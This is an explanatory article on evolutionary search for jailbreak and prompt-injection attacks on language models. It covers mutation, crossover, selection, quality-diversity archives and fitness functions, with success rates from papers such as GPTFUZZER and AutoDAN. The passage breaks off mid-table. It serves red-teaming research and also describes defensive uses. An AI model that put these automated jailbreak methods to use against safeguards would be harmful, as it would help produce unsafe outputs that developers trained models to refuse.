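# Evolutionary search for adversarial prompts: how harmless inputs are mutated into attacks, and what the number of iterations means

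## What is evolutionary search over prompts?

Evolutionary search over prompts is an automated method for finding inputs that make a language model behave unsafely. A program makes several altered copies of a starting text, sends each to the model, scores the replies, and then alters the best-scoring copies again. It stops when a reply meets the goal or when it reaches the limit on tries. The name comes from genetic algorithms, which are optimisation methods modelled loosely on natural selection. Developers and outside researchers use the method to test models, which is called red-teaming, and attackers can use it too. Its targets now include multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, and agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools or operating a computer.

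In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model produces material its developer trained it to refuse. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) splits such an input into a question (the forbidden request) and a template (reusable text that surrounds the question). In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or file for a model to read while it works for an unsuspecting user. *NAAMSE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, attributes the weakness to models' difficulty in separating instructions from data when both arrive in the same text. Many papers call the planted attack *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" for a wider class, which includes a user overriding an application's own instructions.

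### Why an outsider has to search

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each number in the input slightly to increase some score. An attacker can apply this almost directly to an image by brightening some pixels a little and darkening others. Text is harder to adjust because it is discrete, and no word lies a thousandth of the way from "terrible" to "awful". *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the pioneering method for getting around this with access to the weights. It shortlists replacement tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for each position in a suffix, then tries out replacements from that shortlist.

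An outsider has only black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. They could still estimate a gradient by nudging each input number up and down and watching the score, but this takes a huge number of queries. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculated that the plain version of an earlier attack on an image classifier needs two queries for each of 299 × 299 × 3 colour values, or 536,406 queries for a single step. Words can't be nudged up and down like numbers. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) considered turning words into points in a continuous space and moving to nearby points. They rejected this method because swapping every word for a neighbour tends to produce sentences that look odd to a reader.

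The remaining option is trial and error, and how well it works depends on what the target returns. An image classifier typically returns a probability for every label, so a tester can see that a change helped slightly even when the label stayed the same. Some language models expose the probabilities of their output tokens (Yi and colleagues class attacks that use these as white-box, meaning the attacker has inside access). A chat service may return only text, which the tester has to turn into a number before selection can begin.

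### The loop

In a harmless example, a tester wants a way of asking about tulips that a chatbot answers in fewer than twenty words. The tester writes six phrasings, sends them all, and gives higher scores to those that get shorter replies. The six phrasings are the population, and the scoring rule is the fitness function.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the general procedure in three lines. With *P*ₜ for the population at generation *t* and *F* for the fitness function:

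- *M*ₜ = *S*(*P*ₜ; *F*): parent selection *S* picks the candidates that will breed.
- *Q*ₜ = *V*(*M*ₜ): variation *V* turns those parents into new candidates.
- *P*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*P*ₜ ∪ *Q*ₜ; *F*): survivor selection *E* chooses the next population from the old and new candidates together.

In the tulip search, parent selection might take the two phrasings that got the shortest replies. Variation then makes new phrasings by mutation or crossover. Mutation changes one candidate, for example from "Tell me about tulips" to "Tulips, briefly?". Crossover combines two, for instance by joining the opening of one to the ending of another. Survivor selection keeps the best six of the whole pool, and the loop repeats until a reply is under twenty words or the budget runs out.

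Old candidates compete with their offspring, so the best recorded score can never fall. But the prompt with the best score may not be the best prompt, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question and a phrasing may survive on one lucky short reply. Sending each candidate several times and averaging the scores reduces this problem, but multiplies the number of queries.

A search can also keep a population of one. Yi and colleagues describe one such attack, by Andriushchenko and co-workers, which changes a few random tokens in a suffix and keeps the change only if it makes a compliant opening word more probable. This method is simple and takes little compute. A larger population takes more compute per round but preserves several different approaches, so the search can continue if one fails.

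### Units of search effort

Papers report the effort of a search in several units, and the same run can look quick or slow depending on the unit. Suppose the tulip tester keeps six phrasings, sends each one three times per generation, and succeeds in the fourth generation, counting the scoring of the original six as the first.

| Unit | What it counts | Tulip search |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration, or round | One pass of proposing, testing, scoring and selecting | 4 |
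| Generation | An iteration in a search that keeps a population | 4 |
| Query | One input sent to the target model | 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 |
| Rollout | One complete run of an agent on a task | None, since the target is a chatbot |
| Attempt | One case attacked, from seed to success or to the end of the budget | 1 |

The same search can be reported as four rounds or as 72 queries. If the tester had kept only one phrasing at a time, four rounds would have taken 12 queries. If the target had been a shopping agent that needs ten model calls to look up the price of bulbs, the 72 tests would have been 72 rollouts and 720 queries. If a second model grades the replies, its calls are not included in the query count.

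The attack success rate is the share of searches that succeed. If the tester runs the search for twenty different flowers and succeeds with fifteen, the rate is 75%, regardless of how many iterations each success took.

Real figures differ just as much. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) ran 100 generations in each of three settings. The searches used 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 queries because their populations were 10, 20 and 30, and every candidate was tested on 50 requests. Each search looked for a single suffix that would work on any request, so dividing its query count by that of a search aimed at one request would mean little.

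### From pixels to prompts

The early work concerned images. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tried to make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing one pixel. Each candidate consisted of two coordinates and three colour values. The program kept 400 candidates for up to 100 generations. Each new candidate replaced its parent if it scored better, and there was no crossover. On a noisy version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the attack changed the label of 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network, compared with 23% to 35% on the cleaner original set.

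Su and colleagues also tried random pixels as a control, with the same number of evaluations. On one network, random pixels succeeded on 50% of the noisy images and evolution on 69%, so random guessing would have produced most of the successes. On another, the rates were 16% and 64%. A success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the search was effective or the target was easy to fool.

GenAttack made tiny changes across the whole picture and combined candidates by crossover, with a population of only six. It needed a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10, while the earlier gradient-estimating attack needed about two million. Comparing GenAttack with the one-pixel attack shows that a ranking can reverse depending on whether we count generations or queries. Su and colleagues report that the one-pixel attack averaged 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on their CIFAR-10 networks, or about 31 to 50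 generations of 400 evaluations each. GenAttack's 804 queries, at six per generation, come to about 134 generations. It needed more than twice as many generations but less than a tenth of the queries, though the two attacks solve different problems, so these figures don't show which is better. Alzantot, Zhang and their co-authors tested the trade-off directly by varying GenAttack's population size, and found that larger populations succeeded in fewer iterations but used more queries.

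In the same year, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues extended evolutionary search to language. They took film reviews that a classifier had correctly labelled positive or negative and evolved versions with near-synonyms in place of some words. With 60 candidates and at most 20 generations, the search flipped the label of 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that used the same kind of word swap without a population flipped 52%. When 20 volunteers read a sample of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers still matched the original label, so the changes had fooled the classifier without much altering the meaning. The mutation step tried up to four replacement words on the model before choosing one, so a generation of 60 candidates could require nearly 300 queries.

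Evolutionary search over prompts also descends from fuzzing, a software testing method that Yu and colleagues date to work by Miller and others in 1990. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program random or half-random inputs until something breaks. The fuzzer AFL made this an evolutionary process by keeping inputs that reach unexplored parts of the program and mutating them further. *NAAMSE* applies the same cycle of mutating, executing and selecting to agents. The analogy is imperfect because a crash is obvious, whereas a language model keeps running after it gives a forbidden answer, so a judge (a person, a program or another model) has to recognize that the answer is forbidden.

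Evolutionary jailbreaks of language models appeared in 2023. In *Open Sesame!*, Lapid and colleagues evolved strings of random tokens. AutoDAN evolved known jailbreak prompts (a separate, gradient-based method has the same name), and GPTFUZZER had a language model rewrite templates that people had posted online. The image and review attacks targeted small classifiers that returned probabilities, and GPTFUZZER and *Open Sesame!* mostly targeted Llama 2, Vicuna and the ChatGPT of that year. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on current models, but later systems build on their designs.

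### Kinds of seed

A search starts from a text called the seed. Papers often describe the seed as benign, which can mean at least two things, including that the text is harmless as written or that it is harmful in intent but ineffective. In GenAttack, a benign input was a picture that the model classified correctly.

Neutral text, such as an unaltered film review or a string of random tokens, is the most clearly harmless starting point. But a neutral seed can be part of a harmful input. Lapid and colleagues, for example, attached their random tokens to a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

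Evolutionary search can also start from an ordinary task with a legitimate reading. For example, a user might ask a computer-use agent to free up disk space, and the agent could delete either old installers or family photographs. If the search varies the wording until the agent does damage, it has found a failure that needs no attacker, since a real user might type the same sentence. Similarly, Dong and colleagues describe Q-DIG, a system that evolves task instructions on which robot-controlling models fail.

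A third starting point is deceptive content that rarely works, which is benign only in the sense that it is ineffective. A fake pop-up window on a web page is deceptive from the start, but an agent may ignore it. *EVA* (2025), a paper on attacks against agents that read screens, uses unadapted pop-ups as the lower bound for what such an attack can do.

Some searches begin from an existing jailbreak template, which may already work without any mutation. Yu and colleagues gathered 77 human-written templates and tried them on 100 forbidden questions before mutating anything. The best single template succeeded on 99 of the questions with ChatGPT and on 99 with Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The best template succeeded on 20 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had tuned more heavily for safety. A search that began from that collection and reported 99% against ChatGPT might therefore have contributed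 nothing. Yu and colleagues also started searches from templates that had failed, and report success rates above 90% against both ChatGPT and Llama 2.

Results from these different starting points cannot go into one ranking. Some searches start closer to success, so a low number of rounds may reflect a strong seed. Depending on the search, success may mean a forbidden answer, a hijacked action, or damage that nobody requested, and the assumed culprit may be a malicious user, a third party, or no one. A fair comparison within a single kind of seed would at least report how often the unaltered seed succeeds under the same judge, and preferably also how often random changes succeed in the same number of attempts, as Su and colleagues did for pixels.

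### The field in 2026

A 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues shows how far the method has spread. Researchers have attacked classifiers by evolving changes to images, speech, graphs and malware files, and by evolving hidden triggers that an attacker installs during training. For generative models, they have evolved jailbreaks, passages to plant in the document collections that a model retrieves from, and prompts that help to copy a proprietary model. The work on agents is newer. It began with injected content in tables, web pages and screens, and has moved on to scoring an agent's whole sequence of tool calls and altering the environment in which it works. Dong and colleagues call this area emerging, and they list persistent memory, groups of interacting agents and agents with physical bodies as underexplored.

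Much of the survey covers using the same loop for defence. Rainbow Teaming evolves a deliberately varied set of attack prompts and then trains the target model on them. To reduce over-refusal, EVOREFUSE instead evolves harmless requests that look malicious and turns the ones a model wrongly refuses into training data.

The survey maps methods but does not pool their results, which it says would be hard. Studies often change the representation of candidates, the fitness function, the quality of the feedback and the query budget all at once, so it is difficult to tell how much evolution itself contributes. The survey calls for controlled comparisons with other black-box searches. It also says a complete evaluation should specify the target, the threat model, the judge, the total budget and its unit, the stopping condition and the number of independent runs.

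## How does the search rewrite a prompt?

A search can only find texts that its edits can produce, so its designer must first decide how to represent a prompt. Published systems treat it as a sequence of tokens, an arrangement of sentences, or a whole text for a language model to rewrite. The choice affects how well the search works and whether the result reads like ordinary writing.

### A worked example

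Suppose a toy program grades restaurant reviews by counting words. It adds a point for each *fresh*, *kind*, *like*, *pretty*, *warm* or *well*, and subtracts a point for each *bland*, *cold*, *dull* or *slow*. It labels a review positive if it scores three points or more.

A tester starts with a neutral review and three rewordings of it. After each generation, the two best reviews survive unchanged and two new ones replace the rest. One new review comes from crossover, which joins the first sentence of one survivor to the second sentence of the other. The other new review comes from mutation, which changes a few words in a survivor.

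| Generation | New review | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. The soup tasted of leeks. The waiter took ten minutes. | Neutral seed | 0 |
| 1 | B. The soup tasted like leeks. The waiter took ten minutes. | Rewording of A | 1 |
| 1 | C. The soup tasted of leeks. The waiter was slow. | Rewording of A | −1 |
| 1 | D. The soup tasted of leeks. The waiter took a pretty long time. | Rewording of A | 1 |
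| 2 | E. The soup tasted like leeks. The waiter took a pretty long time. | Crossover of B and D | 2 |
| 2 | F. The soup tasted bland. The waiter took a pretty long time. | Mutation of D | 0 |
| 3 | G. The soup tasted like leeks. The waiter took ten minutes. | Crossover of E and B | 1 |
| 3 | H. The soup tasted kind of like leeks. The waiter took a pretty long time. | Mutation of E | 3 |

B and D survive the first generation. In the second, E scores highest, and B wins a coin toss against D for the other place. H then reaches three points, so the program labels it positive, although it still reads as a lukewarm review of a restaurant with slow service. The search raised the score by using *kind*, *like* and *pretty*, which earn points even when they aren't used as praise.

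### Tokens

In the simplest representation, used by Lapid and colleagues, a candidate is a list of 20, 40 or 60 token numbers that need not form meaningful text. The program appends this list to the user's request. It creates the first population by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. To choose a parent, the program picks two candidates at random and takes the fitter one, a method called tournament selection.

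Crossover cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps their tails. With the parents "tulip rose fern moss ivy" and "one two three four five" and a cut after the third word, the offspring are "tulip rose fern four five" and "one two three moss ivy". Mutation replaces tokens at random positions with random tokens.

None of these steps keeps the text readable. Lapid and colleagues describe the results as "garbage" tokens and note that a filter might catch them by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their evolved suffixes succeeded on roughly 95% of unseen requests with Vicuna-7B and 98% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, the researchers set up both models to open with one of two fixed phrases and counted a success when the compliant phrase appeared without a refusal. These rates are for 2023 models and are not comparable with the ones below.

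*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readable suffixes work better. It ran a similar algorithm with ten suffixes, 100 generations and 20 sampled requests per suffix, or about 20,000 queries if every suffix is tested in every generation. One version started from random tokens, and the other from sentences that a language model wrote around words drawn from a list of 5,000 common English words. Crossover and mutation then cut and replaced words with no check on grammar, so the readability came from the starting sentences and later edits could reduce it.

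On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, harmful requests succeeded 6.0% of the time with no suffix, 12.0% with a meaningless one and 19.6% with a meaningful one. Cutting suffixes to less than the length of the request reduced success from 18.4% to 13.2%. On Qwen 2.5 3B, requests succeeded 92.9% of the time with no suffix, and both kinds of suffix lowered the rate slightly. The comparison did not include random suffixes that had not been evolved, so some of the gain on Llama may come from adding any extra text, just as random pixels accounted for much of the success in the one-pixel attack.

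### Sentences and paragraphs

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a complete piece of prose as each candidate. It started from a role-play jailbreak that people had written by hand and shared online. A language model reworded this seed many times to fill the first population, and the search then worked on two levels.

At the sentence level, the search changes words. It gives each word the average score of all the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round to limit the influence of one odd result. High-scoring words tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. In the restaurant example, *like* would score higher than *of* and would probably spread to other reviews.

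At the paragraph level, crossover swaps whole sentences between two prompts at up to five points. For mutation, the search instructs a language model to revise a prompt without changing its length. The search runs one paragraph-level step after every five sentence-level steps.

The text stays fairly readable because the edits move whole sentences or swap words for others of similar meaning. Every candidate also descends from the same original, so a sentence from one usually fits into another. Liu and colleagues measured average perplexities of 37 to 54, against 23 for the handwritten seed and 459 to 1,532 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The method's score depends on the probability that the target assigns to a compliant opening, so the method isn't fully black-box.

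On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the handwritten seed succeeded on 2.3% of requests. Liu and colleagues then added the parts of their system one at a time:

| Version | Success rate on Llama 2 | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain genetic algorithm with synonym swaps | 27.3% | 838 |
| With the handwritten jailbreak as seed | 41.5% | 767 |
| With rewording by a language model | 56.2% | 723 |
| With the two-level search | 60.8% | 715 |

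The seed and the language model each added about 14 percentage points, and the two-level search added less than five. These figures could depend on the order in which Liu and colleagues added the parts. They also report that the one-level search got stuck while the two-level search kept improving. But on Vicuna, where both versions were near the maximum score, the one-level version did slightly better when GPT-4 judged the replies (95.0% against 91.7%).

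Much of the language model's contribution probably came before the search began. Mutation had only a 1% chance of changing each prompt, so the model rarely rewrote anything during the search. In a separate test on 100 requests, filling the first population with synonym swaps instead of language-model rewordings cut the success rate from 51% to 33%. These results are old, and newer models resisted the attack even then. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked on 66% of requests against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but on fewer than 1% against the June version of GPT-4.

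### Whole texts

In GPTFUZZER, a language model makes every edit. One candidate is a template with a gap for the question, and Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT five ways to change it:

- *Generate* writes a new template in the same style with different content.
- *Crossover* merges two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds material at the beginning, because the model often failed to insert it in the middle when asked.
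- *Shorten* condenses the template.
- *Rephrase* keeps the meaning and changes the wording.

*Generate* might use review H to produce an equally lukewarm review of a fish stew, while *crossover* would blend two reviews into one instead of cutting them at a fixed point. The result is readable because the language model writes fluently by default. The model also chooses its words somewhat randomly, so the same edit to the same template can give different results.

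Although the language model wrote fluently, Yu and colleagues found that its templates often shared expressions and structures, and that it was hard to reach new patterns of attack from human-written seeds. The edits also did not change the forbidden question, so a keyword filter could still catch it.

Later work focuses less on wording. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) defines a candidate as a strategy, such as a hypothetical framing, combined with a way of encoding the request. There are far fewer strategies than possible texts, so this search covers a smaller space, but a developer can see what kind of weakness each result represents and group similar ones.

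### A population or a single lineage

A single-lineage search would have worked well on the restaurant reviews. If it started from A and made the three useful changes in turn, it would need four tests, plus one for every change that failed. The population search needed eight tests, or twelve if the program scores the survivors again in each generation. The toy scorer gives a point for each listed word regardless of the others, so every useful change raises the score immediately and the search has no dead ends.

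On a real target, a search that keeps one prompt and accepts only improvements may reach a point where every small edit lowers the score, and it will stop there even if a larger edit would raise it. A search that keeps a population can continue from its other prompts, and crossover can make a large edit by combining parts that have already scored well in different prompts. Crossover made E by joining improvements from two different reviews.

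Some evidence suggests that crossover helps. Yu and colleagues ran their search on Llama 2 with one type of edit at a time and recorded how many of 100 questions the best resulting template got the model to answer. Crossover alone reached 47%, each of the other four edits alone reached 23% to 39%, and all five together reached 60%. They did not test the other four together without crossover, so the figures don't show how much worse the full search would do without it.

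A larger population also requires more queries per generation, and the extra queries don't always raise the success rate. Lapid and colleagues used three times as many queries with their largest population as with their smallest, but the average success rates were almost the same. The rates were so close to 100% that extra candidates could do little to raise them.

GPTFUZZER falls between the two designs. It keeps a growing pool of templates but makes only one new template per round, which it adds to the pool if it succeeds on at least one question. With 100 questions per template, a limit of 50,000 queries allows about 500 new templates. The target's query count also excludes the queries used for rewriting. Yu and colleagues used more than 300 million tokens in their queries to ChatGPT, which was both the rewriter and one of the targets.

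Rewriting without selection seems to achieve much less. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times, with no feedback from the target. The rewrites did about as well as the human-written templates and succeeded on fewer than 20% of questions across the Llama 2 models. The five best evolved templates together succeeded on around 80% of questions with the largest of those models. But the search that produced them could use up to 80,000 queries, so the gap reflects the extra queries as well as the value of feedback.

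### Keeping the best without losing variety

Most of these systems copy their best candidates unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. Lapid and colleagues kept the top fifth, and Liu and colleagues kept the top tenth. Without elitism, a search can lose its best prompt to an edit that makes it worse.

Elitism also makes the candidates more alike, because the same few parents keep producing offspring. By the third generation of the restaurant example, all four remaining reviews say that the soup tasted like leeks. E and B share their first sentence, so crossing them produced G, an exact copy of B. Once the candidates are this similar, crossover produces little that is new, and the search depends on mutation. The search can then stall on a mediocre prompt, which is called premature convergence.

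A designer can reduce the problem by sometimes letting weaker candidates breed. In tournament selection, smaller tournaments make this more likely. On Llama 3.2, Anifer and colleagues got success rates of 14.6% with tournaments of two and 17.0% with tournaments of three, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

GPTFUZZER faced a similar problem when it chose which template to rewrite next. One option was a standard formula that gives each template the score

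r̄ + c √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, *N* is the number of rounds, *n* is the number of times the search has already picked the template, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours templates that have done well, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. Yu and colleagues found that this rule still concentrated on the descendants of a few early successes.

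Their alternative arranges templates in a family tree and searches down from the original seeds. It sometimes stops early to pick an ancestor instead of its newest descendant, and it reduces the reward for successes by templates many generations from the seed. With this method, the best template succeeded on 60% of questions, compared with 55% under the standard formula and 37% with random selection. Strict rotation, which spreads effort evenly across templates, did worst, at 29%.

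### Archives of different kinds

All of these methods still rank every candidate on one scale. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a search using a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same effective family of attacks. A developer who then defends against that family may learn nothing about the others.

Quality-diversity search addresses this by keeping the best candidate of each kind. A widely used version, MAP-Elites, stores candidates in a grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out its steps, which are simple:

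1. Fill some cells of the grid with starting candidates, placing each according to its features.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random and mutate it.
3. Score the new candidate and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it beats the candidate already there, then return to step 2.

In the restaurant example, a grid could have one cell for reviews where the listed praise words appear only in the food sentence, one for reviews where they appear only in the service sentence, and one for reviews where they appear in both. B, D and E would each hold a different cell, so D, which lost its place in the original search on a coin toss, would not compete with B.

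*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies MAP-Elites to adversarial prompts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the system, describes a grid of prompts whose dimensions might be the risk category, such as cybercrime, and the style of attack. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and the features that the next prompt should have. A language model rewrites the stored prompt to fit those features, the target model answers the new prompt, and another model judges the answer. The system thus chooses a grid cell before rewriting the prompt, whereas plain MAP-Elites determines the cell after making a change.

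The thesis gives two reasons for storing different kinds of prompts together. A prompt that works for one type of harm may work for another after small changes, so an entry in one cell can be a useful seed for neighbouring cells. Developers also need varied examples to train a model to resist attacks, and a search for a single best prompt would not supply them.

The main drawback of the archive is that it divides the search's attempts among many cells. With a hypothetical grid of 100 cells and 1,000 new prompts, each cell gets ten attempts on average, so the best prompt in any one cell may be weaker than one found by a search devoted to that cell. The designer also has to choose the features in advance, and the grid cannot separate kinds of attack that those features don't distinguish.

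Newer systems sort prompts differently. The archive in *Quality-Diversity Evolution* sorts attacks by strategy and encoding method, partly because models that write attacks tend to repeat themselves. *Incremental Speciation* replaces the grid with species, which are groups of prompts with similar text. A network of connections then determines which prompts can breed with each other.

### What drives progress

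Two studies from 2026 looked at what makes these searches succeed, one by varying the building blocks and the other by varying the language model that rewrites the prompts.

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used evolutionary search to study a model's weaknesses rather than to maximise successful attacks. Its program assembled candidates from phrases, blocks of tokens, separators and target instructions, then sent them to Llama 3 8B Instruct. When a block of tokens scored well repeatedly, the program saved it as a new phrase that later candidates could use whole. In the restaurant example, this would mean saving "kind of like" as a single unit after it had earned points in several reviews.

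The experimenters ran the search six times, changing only the pool of parts. A curated pool of 5,000 tokens produced 40 new saved phrases and covered 53.3% of the study's token-exploit category. A random pool of the same size produced none. Most of the successful parts came from program code and web markup, which the experimenters take as a sign that safety training interacts with what the model learned from code.

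The same search procedure therefore produced very different results depending on its starting material. Similarly, in AutoDAN, a better seed and first population improved results more than the two-level search did. But a curated pool contains its curators' guesses about what will work, so they may have discovered some of what works before the search started. The number of saved phrases is also an indirect measure, since it counts phrases that repeatedly scored well, not requests that the model wrongly answered.

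Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, kept the search fixed and compared 15 language models as the editor. They used eight harmless tasks: two route-planning problems, two prompt-writing tasks, two equation-finding tasks and two box-packing problems. For each task, every model started from the same population and produced ten new candidates in each of 30 generations. Each model ran twice on each task, for a total of 72,000 model calls.

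Models that were good at solving a task in one attempt tended to finish with better solutions, but models with nearly the same initial ability could reach very different final results. How often a search beat its own best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as initial ability did. The successful searches made frequent small improvements, while the weaker ones moved between very different solutions and occasionally made a large gain. The novelty of the solutions did not predict the final result.

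Part of this finding is true almost by definition, because a search that keeps improving on its best score will usually finish with a high one. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a new candidate improved on its own parents. This rate also predicted the final result, and once they accounted for it, the size of the edits no longer mattered. Large edits seemed to hurt mainly because they were less likely to produce improvements.

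The researchers then had a model that was worse at making small improvements produce some of the search's candidates. They chose pairs of models with similar initial ability. As the worse improver produced a larger share of the candidates, results fell steadily on a route-planning task and a box-packing task. The effect was smaller and less consistent on writing a prompt for summarising dialogue. Swapping models can change more than the rate of improvement, so even this experiment does not fully isolate the cause.

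Zhang and colleagues measured progress towards one best solution, whereas a quality-diversity archive is meant to find many kinds of weakness, so their finding about novelty does not undermine such archives. Even for a single goal, they found that novelty helped when the population had already gathered around good solutions. The study also suggests testing how reliably a model improves a draft before choosing it to rewrite prompts, since some mid-sized models gained more per dollar than stronger, more expensive ones.

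It is less clear how well this applies to attacks. In all eight tasks, slightly improving a poor but valid solution could raise its score. If a model refuses every request in much the same words, the search may have no small improvements to build on, unless the scoring rule gives different refusals different scores.

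## How does the search decide which prompt is better?

A search can build on small improvements only if its fitness function registers them. Suppose the owner of a garden-shop chatbot has told it not to discuss tulips, and a tester is looking for a wording that gets it to reveal when to plant the bulbs. Four prompts produce four replies:

1. "I can't discuss tulips."
2. "I can't discuss tulips, but most spring bulbs go in during autumn."
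3. "Sure! Tulips are a lovely choice."
4. "October or November is best."

Only reply 4 answers the question. Reply 2 is a near miss, and reply 3 sounds willing but contains no date. A score based on the opening words would put reply 3 first, while a score that records only success or failure would treat replies 1, 2 and 3 as equally bad. Published searches mostly use one of four kinds of score:

| Score | Formula | What the tester needs | What a near miss reveals |
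|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an opening | *F* = *P*(opening, given the prompt) | The target's token probabilities | A lot, even while the model still refuses |
| Embedding similarity | *F* = cos(reply, target reply) | Reply text and an embedding model | Something, but the number also reflects topic and wording |
| Graded judge | *F* = *g*(reply), for example from 0 to 1 | Reply text and a classifier or judge model | As much as the judge's scale can distinguish |
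| Success or failure | *F* = 1 or 0 | Reply text and any judge | Nothing |

### The probability of a compliant opening

Refusals usually show in the first few words, so a tester can score a prompt by how likely the reply is to start compliantly. Bonin, Cusin and colleagues (2025), in *A Genetic Algorithm Framework for Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, a paper for the evolutionary-computing conference GECCO, used the single word "Sure". They wanted suffixes that work on several requests, so they added up the probabilities:

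*F*ₙ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of requests and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the reply to request *i* begins with "Sure" when the suffix is attached. A rise in *p*ᵢ from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as progress, although the model would still almost always refuse. The sum doesn't reward consistency, so with two requests, a suffix that scores 0.9 and 0.1 ties with one that scores 0.5 on both.

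The search kept a population of 50 suffixes, each 25 tokens long, for 1,000 generations and scored each suffix on one to five requests. Each run therefore scored about 50,000 suffixes and used up to 250,000 queries with five requests. Bonin and colleagues compared it with the single-lineage random search by Andriushchenko and co-workers, which got the same number of evaluations. Over 30 runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the genetic algorithm reached significantly higher scores for every number of requests, with the average probability per request approaching 0.75. Suffixes evolved on two or more requests had median success rates of 80% to 90% on 50 new requests, and using more than two helped little further. The suffixes sat inside a handwritten template that already pushed the model to comply, but the researchers chose requests that the model did not answer with the template alone.

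These success rates also depend on how the researchers defined success. A reply counted if it began with "Sure" and was at least three times as long as the opening the template asked for. When the researchers also accepted two other compliant openings, the medians rose. They had inspected replies to see how many successes their rule missed, but did not report how many counted replies contained anything harmful.

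### Similarity to a target reply

A tester who receives only text can compare it with a reply they would like to get. Lapid and colleagues did this with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

*F* = (**r** · **t**) / (‖**r**‖ ‖**t**‖)

where **r** is the embedding of the actual reply and **t** is the embedding of the target reply. In the tulip search, the target might be "Sure, here is when to plant tulips". Almost every reply gets a different number, but the differences can mislead. "I can't discuss tulips" shares its subject with the target and could score higher than "October or November is best", which doesn't mention tulips at all.

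Anifer and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the reply's similarity to a typical refusal, then averaging over several requests. They also gave a score of −1 whenever they detected a refusal. The −1 score separates refusals from answers more sharply, but it removes the differences between refusals, so replies 1 and 2 would tie and the search would no longer favor the near miss.

### A graded judge

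A judge that grades the content of the reply does not need a target text. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, used one in EvoTox, a system that looks for natural-sounding prompts that draw rude or hateful replies. Their judge was Perspective, a classifier from Google that websites use to moderate comments. It gives a text six scores between 0 and 1, covering severe toxicity, insults, profanity, attacks on identity, threats and sexually explicit content. EvoTox takes the highest:

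*F* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₆)

Using the maximum score worked better in the researchers' tests than using the average. An average would hide a reply that is extreme in one respect, since a reply that scores 0.9 for insults and 0 for everything else would average only 0.15. Each score is the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a reply that scores 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 0.4.

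EvoTox keeps one prompt at a time. In each of ten generations, a language model rewords the prompt in five ways, the target answers all five, and a judge scores the replies. The best rewording replaces the current prompt if it scores at least as well, so a full search takes 50 tests. Grading a reply took about 0.1 seconds and generating one took about 10, so the judge added very little to the running time.

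One version of the search halves any score above 0.35, the average level at which the search had stopped improving. A prompt that scores 0.5 then counts as 0.25 and loses to one that scores 0.3. This is meant to push the search away from prompts it can no longer improve. In most runs, halving made no statistically significant difference to the final toxicity, though it often produced a higher peak.

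Corbo and colleagues report that EvoTox elicited more toxic replies than random questions, published jailbreak prompts or AutoDAN. But they compared the methods on the same Perspective score that EvoTox maximises, which gave it an advantage. Their random baseline also used unaltered questions from a dataset. Rewordings chosen at random would have been a better control, because the language model was told to reword questions towards insults and prejudice, which might have raised the score even without selection.

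### Success or failure

The simplest score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common version searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This check takes little computation, but it would count reply 3 as a success. A model or a person can judge the whole reply instead, but every failure still scores 0, so selection is random until the first success.

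Testing each prompt on many requests gives a somewhat more detailed score than a single success or failure. In GPTFUZZER, a template that succeeds on three of 100 questions can rank above one that succeeds on two. An attack on an agent often gives only a yes-or-no result, because the agent either carries out the planted action or doesn't.

### Scoring several aims at once

A prompt may also need to be short, fluent or harmless in appearance, and these aims can conflict with success. Suppose that a graded judge scores four prompts in the tulip search as follows:

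| Prompt | Judge's score | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60 |
| B | 0.7 | 20 |
| C | 0.6 | 35 |
| D | 0.3 | 8 |

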